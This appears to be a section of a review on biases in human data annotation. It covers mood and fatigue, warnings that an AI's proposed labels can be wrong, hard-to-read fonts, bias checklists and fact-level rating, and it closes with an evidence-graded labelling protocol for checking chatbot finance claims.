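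### What is known about annotators' mood and fatigue

An annotator's mood could make them more or less careful, as well as pushing their judgements in one direction. A change in care would alter the amount of random error (*e* in the rating formula from the first section) without favouring any particular answer. Tiredness would probably mainly increase random error, though a tired annotator who checks proposed labels may also accept more of them.

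In the master's thesis *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (University of Coimbra), Mortágua (2025) tried to use such changes in accuracy. In active learning, a model selects the examples it would learn most from, and people label them. Mortágua designed a system that chooses who labels each example based on each annotator's past accuracy, current mood and recent workload. On five datasets, including handwritten digits and measurements of wine, this system produced fewer labelling errors than one that used past accuracy alone.

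However, all the annotators were simulated. Mortágua assumed that each extra point of mood on a ten-point scale raises accuracy by 6%. In the simulation, fatigue set in after 50 labels and grew with every 20 more, and each level of fatigue lowered performance by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another. Since cheerful, rested annotators were assumed to make fewer errors, a system that picks them was bound to do well. The results show that the system can use information about mood and fatigue if the assumptions are true, but they don't provide evidence that the assumptions are true.

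The 6% figure is half of the 12% gain in productivity that two earlier studies linked to greater happiness. One study looked at telephone sales staff, and the other had students add two-digit numbers. Mortágua halved the gain because productivity includes speed, and acknowledges that neither study involved annotation. A cheerful annotator might even be less careful, since sad people examined arguments more closely than happy people did in some of the persuasion experiments described earlier.

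There is therefore very little direct evidence. No study seems to have both measured the moods of working annotators and compared their labels with known answers. Beck and colleagues' workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others. The faster pace could reflect practice as much as fatigue, and the researchers note that ten tables may be too few for fatigue to appear.

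### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is the simplest remedy. In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute told some of their 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. In the second, with 198 people recruited online, they told some participants only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. They repeated this general warning in the third, with 243 people. After 60 samples, the researchers switched the AI off and participants classified 25 more alone.

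The table gives the percentage of errors on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment and information | With AI labels | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| First: "20% wrong" | 13 | 7 |
| First: "80% correct" | 20 | 13 |
| First: no figure | 29 | 19 |
| Second: general warning | 17 | 14 |
| Second: no warning | 30 | 28 |
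| Third: general warning | 32 | 15 |
| Third: no warning | 35 | 24 |
| Third: never saw AI labels | 4 | 6 |

The general warning appeared to cut errors almost by half in the second experiment but made hardly any difference in the third while the labels were visible. The samples were small, so the true effect may lie somewhere in between. Vicente and Matute recommend stating how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. Their students made fewer errors with the error-rate wording, but the difference was not statistically significant.

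They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning helped people once the AI was off, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never seen the labels, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the benefit is uncertain.

Lack of awareness that the AI made errors may not have been the main problem. In the first experiment, students who received no figure estimated afterwards that 22% of the AI's labels had been wrong, close to the true 17%, yet they followed the wrong labels most often. To avoid an error, an annotator has to doubt a wrong label when it appears, and a general warning doesn't identify which labels are wrong. General warnings also made no reliable difference to the illusory truth effect.

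### Making the text harder to read

If people get careless when information is easy to process, making it harder to process might make them think. A 2007 experiment by Adam Alter and collaborators made this idea famous. They gave 40 people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of those who read the problems in a normal font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who read them in a barely legible font.

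The finding did not replicate. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original data with 16 replication attempts, for a total of 7,365 people according to Collins in *The study that just won't die*. Hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly but did not help them solve more problems. Meyer and colleagues also found no benefit when they looked at people of different cognitive ability, different settings and different ways of presenting the problems. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) also found no benefit, whatever people's skill with numbers.

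Difficult text may even make people rely more on shortcuts. *Disfluency Increases Reliance on Heuristic Cues in Consumer Choice* (Mohsenin and Munz, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments in which people chose between two household products. One had better features, and the other had only a better-known brand or a recommendation. In the last experiment, with 604 people, 20% chose the recommended toaster when the descriptions were easy to read and 40% when they were hard to read.

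When the researchers instead asked which toaster had the better features, 16% of answers were wrong with the hard font, compared with 10% with the easy one. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that harder reading improves accuracy. A proposed label resembles a recommendation, so an annotator who struggles to read a badly scanned table may rely on the label more. Nobody seems to have tested this with labelling. In another experiment, warning people that the font would be hard to read reduced its effect, as one would expect if they had mistaken difficulty in reading for difficulty in choosing.

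### Checklists for designing a task

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adapts a list of 12 questions that Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors wrote for business decisions. A researcher is meant to go through the adapted list before collecting any data. One question is whether workers could be swayed by how much they like the items. For example, people judging which products are relevant to a search for "paella pan" may favour a brand they like. The researcher can ask workers how much they like each product and test whether liking predicts their answers.

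This question covers validation bias fairly well. No question on the list is specifically about ease of processing, although the researchers mention familiarity under liking, and another question is about details that stand out, such as titles in capital letters.

Draws and colleagues tried the checklist on a task in which workers rated how strongly search results supported or opposed a position, such as "zoos should exist". In a pilot with 109 workers, agreement was only 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Workers' ratings correlated with their own opinions (0.27) and with the first rating they gave (0.31). The second correlation might mean that the first rating served as an anchor, but it would also appear if some workers gave high ratings throughout.

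For the main study, the researchers removed ambiguous search results and recruited workers with better records. Agreement rose to 0.79 and both correlations fell close to zero. This was not a controlled test of the checklist. Removing items that people disagree about will raise agreement even if every worker is as biased as before. With only 56 workers, a correlation of 0.27 would have been significant only about half the time. Developers also often need human judgement most for ambiguous items.

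The checklist is more useful as a reminder to measure biases than as a proven cure. Draws and colleagues applied it to 27 published crowdsourcing studies and judged that liking could have influenced the answers in 15 of them. Only 8 of the 27 had considered any such bias. *Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2024) offers a longer list, which might be harder to use. It collects 221 cognitive biases, selects 39 that could affect fact-checkers, and proposes 11 countermeasures.

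### Rating single facts

In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues at Amazon (2024) argue that people can mistake a language model's fluent wording for accuracy, especially when they rate a whole answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Of 19 medical papers they examined, 9 had used such scales to judge whether a model's answers were correct or complete. As a remedy, they recommend splitting an answer into single facts, having people check each one, and adding up the results.

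For the credit card example in the first section, the list might include "the debt costs about 480 dollars a year" and "the savings earn about 80". The warm, clear answer and the curt, dense one would produce the same list, so they would get the same accuracy score. The annotator would not see the congratulation or the nested brackets. A separate question about which answer was easier to follow could still give credit for clarity.

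The advice is sensible, but Elangovan and colleagues offered it in a position paper and did not test it. They expect single-fact ratings to be more consistent, but consistent ratings can share a bias. Splitting an answer also doesn't remove every effect of ease, because the repetition experiments found one even with single statements. If annotators see the facts inside the original answer, their opinion of the whole may influence each rating, as it seemed to when Hosking and colleagues asked about errors one type at a time. Presenting the facts separately, in plain words, should reduce this risk. The method can't measure whether an answer is coherent, as Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge, and someone has to list the facts without leaving out an important claim.

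The framework also covers the choice of test questions, safety and cost. Its other advice on bias includes shuffling the order of models' answers and using questions with known answers to find unsuitable annotators. Elangovan and colleagues also suggest asking the same person to rate an item more than once, because in one study of recommendation systems 65% of users changed a rating when asked again soon afterwards.

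### A labelling protocol

Suppose a team wants to label 5,000 claims from chatbot answers about household finance as true or false, and record the correct figure for each false claim. A model proposes a label for every claim. The table lists steps the team could take, with the evidence for each.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Go through the checklist and ask annotators how much they like a sample of the original answers | Plausible | Draws and colleagues' case study changed several things at once |
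| 2. Teach the rules, then test annotators on claims with known answers | Plausible | Beck and colleagues found that workers missed most errors involving the rules, but did not test training |
| 3. Split answers into single claims in plain wording | Plausible | Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting but ran no experiment |
| 4. Use clear, readable type | Evidence against the alternative | Hard-to-read fonts did not improve reasoning in Meyer and colleagues' pooled data |
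| 5. Have annotators judge each claim before they see the model's label | Partly tested | People in Vicente and Matute's study who never saw labels avoided the AI's errors, and judging truth at first reading weakens the effect of repetition |
| 6. State the model's error rate beside its label | Mixed evidence | Warnings helped in two of Vicente and Matute's experiments but not reliably in the third |
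| 7. Have one group judge the claims and another find the correct figures | Partly tested | Beck and colleagues found fewer missed errors without required corrections, but did not test the use of two groups |
| 8. Keep sessions short and shuffle the order of claims | Plausible | Nobody has established how quickly annotators tire |

The second group in step 7 should be able to restore a claim that the first group marked false, because people who don't have to supply a correction also make more needless changes. Step 5 uses up much of the time that pre-annotation saves. If the team doesn't have time to do this step for every claim, it could reserve the step for claims where a wrong label would do the most harm, and show annotators the model's label from the start for the rest.

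The team can also measure how much the proposed labels influence its own annotators. It mixes in 400 claims that experts have already settled, and gives half of them a wrong proposed label. Two annotators judge each claim, one who sees the label from the start and one who never sees it. Suppose that, on the 200 claims with wrong labels, annotators who see the label agree with it 30% of the time, while those who don't see it make the same mistake 12% of the time. Seeing a wrong label then adds about 18 percentage points of error, give or take 8. The team uses the other 200 claims, which have correct labels, to measure how often a correct label prevents a mistake. With both figures and an estimate of how often its model is wrong, the team can work out whether showing the labels improves the data or makes it worse.
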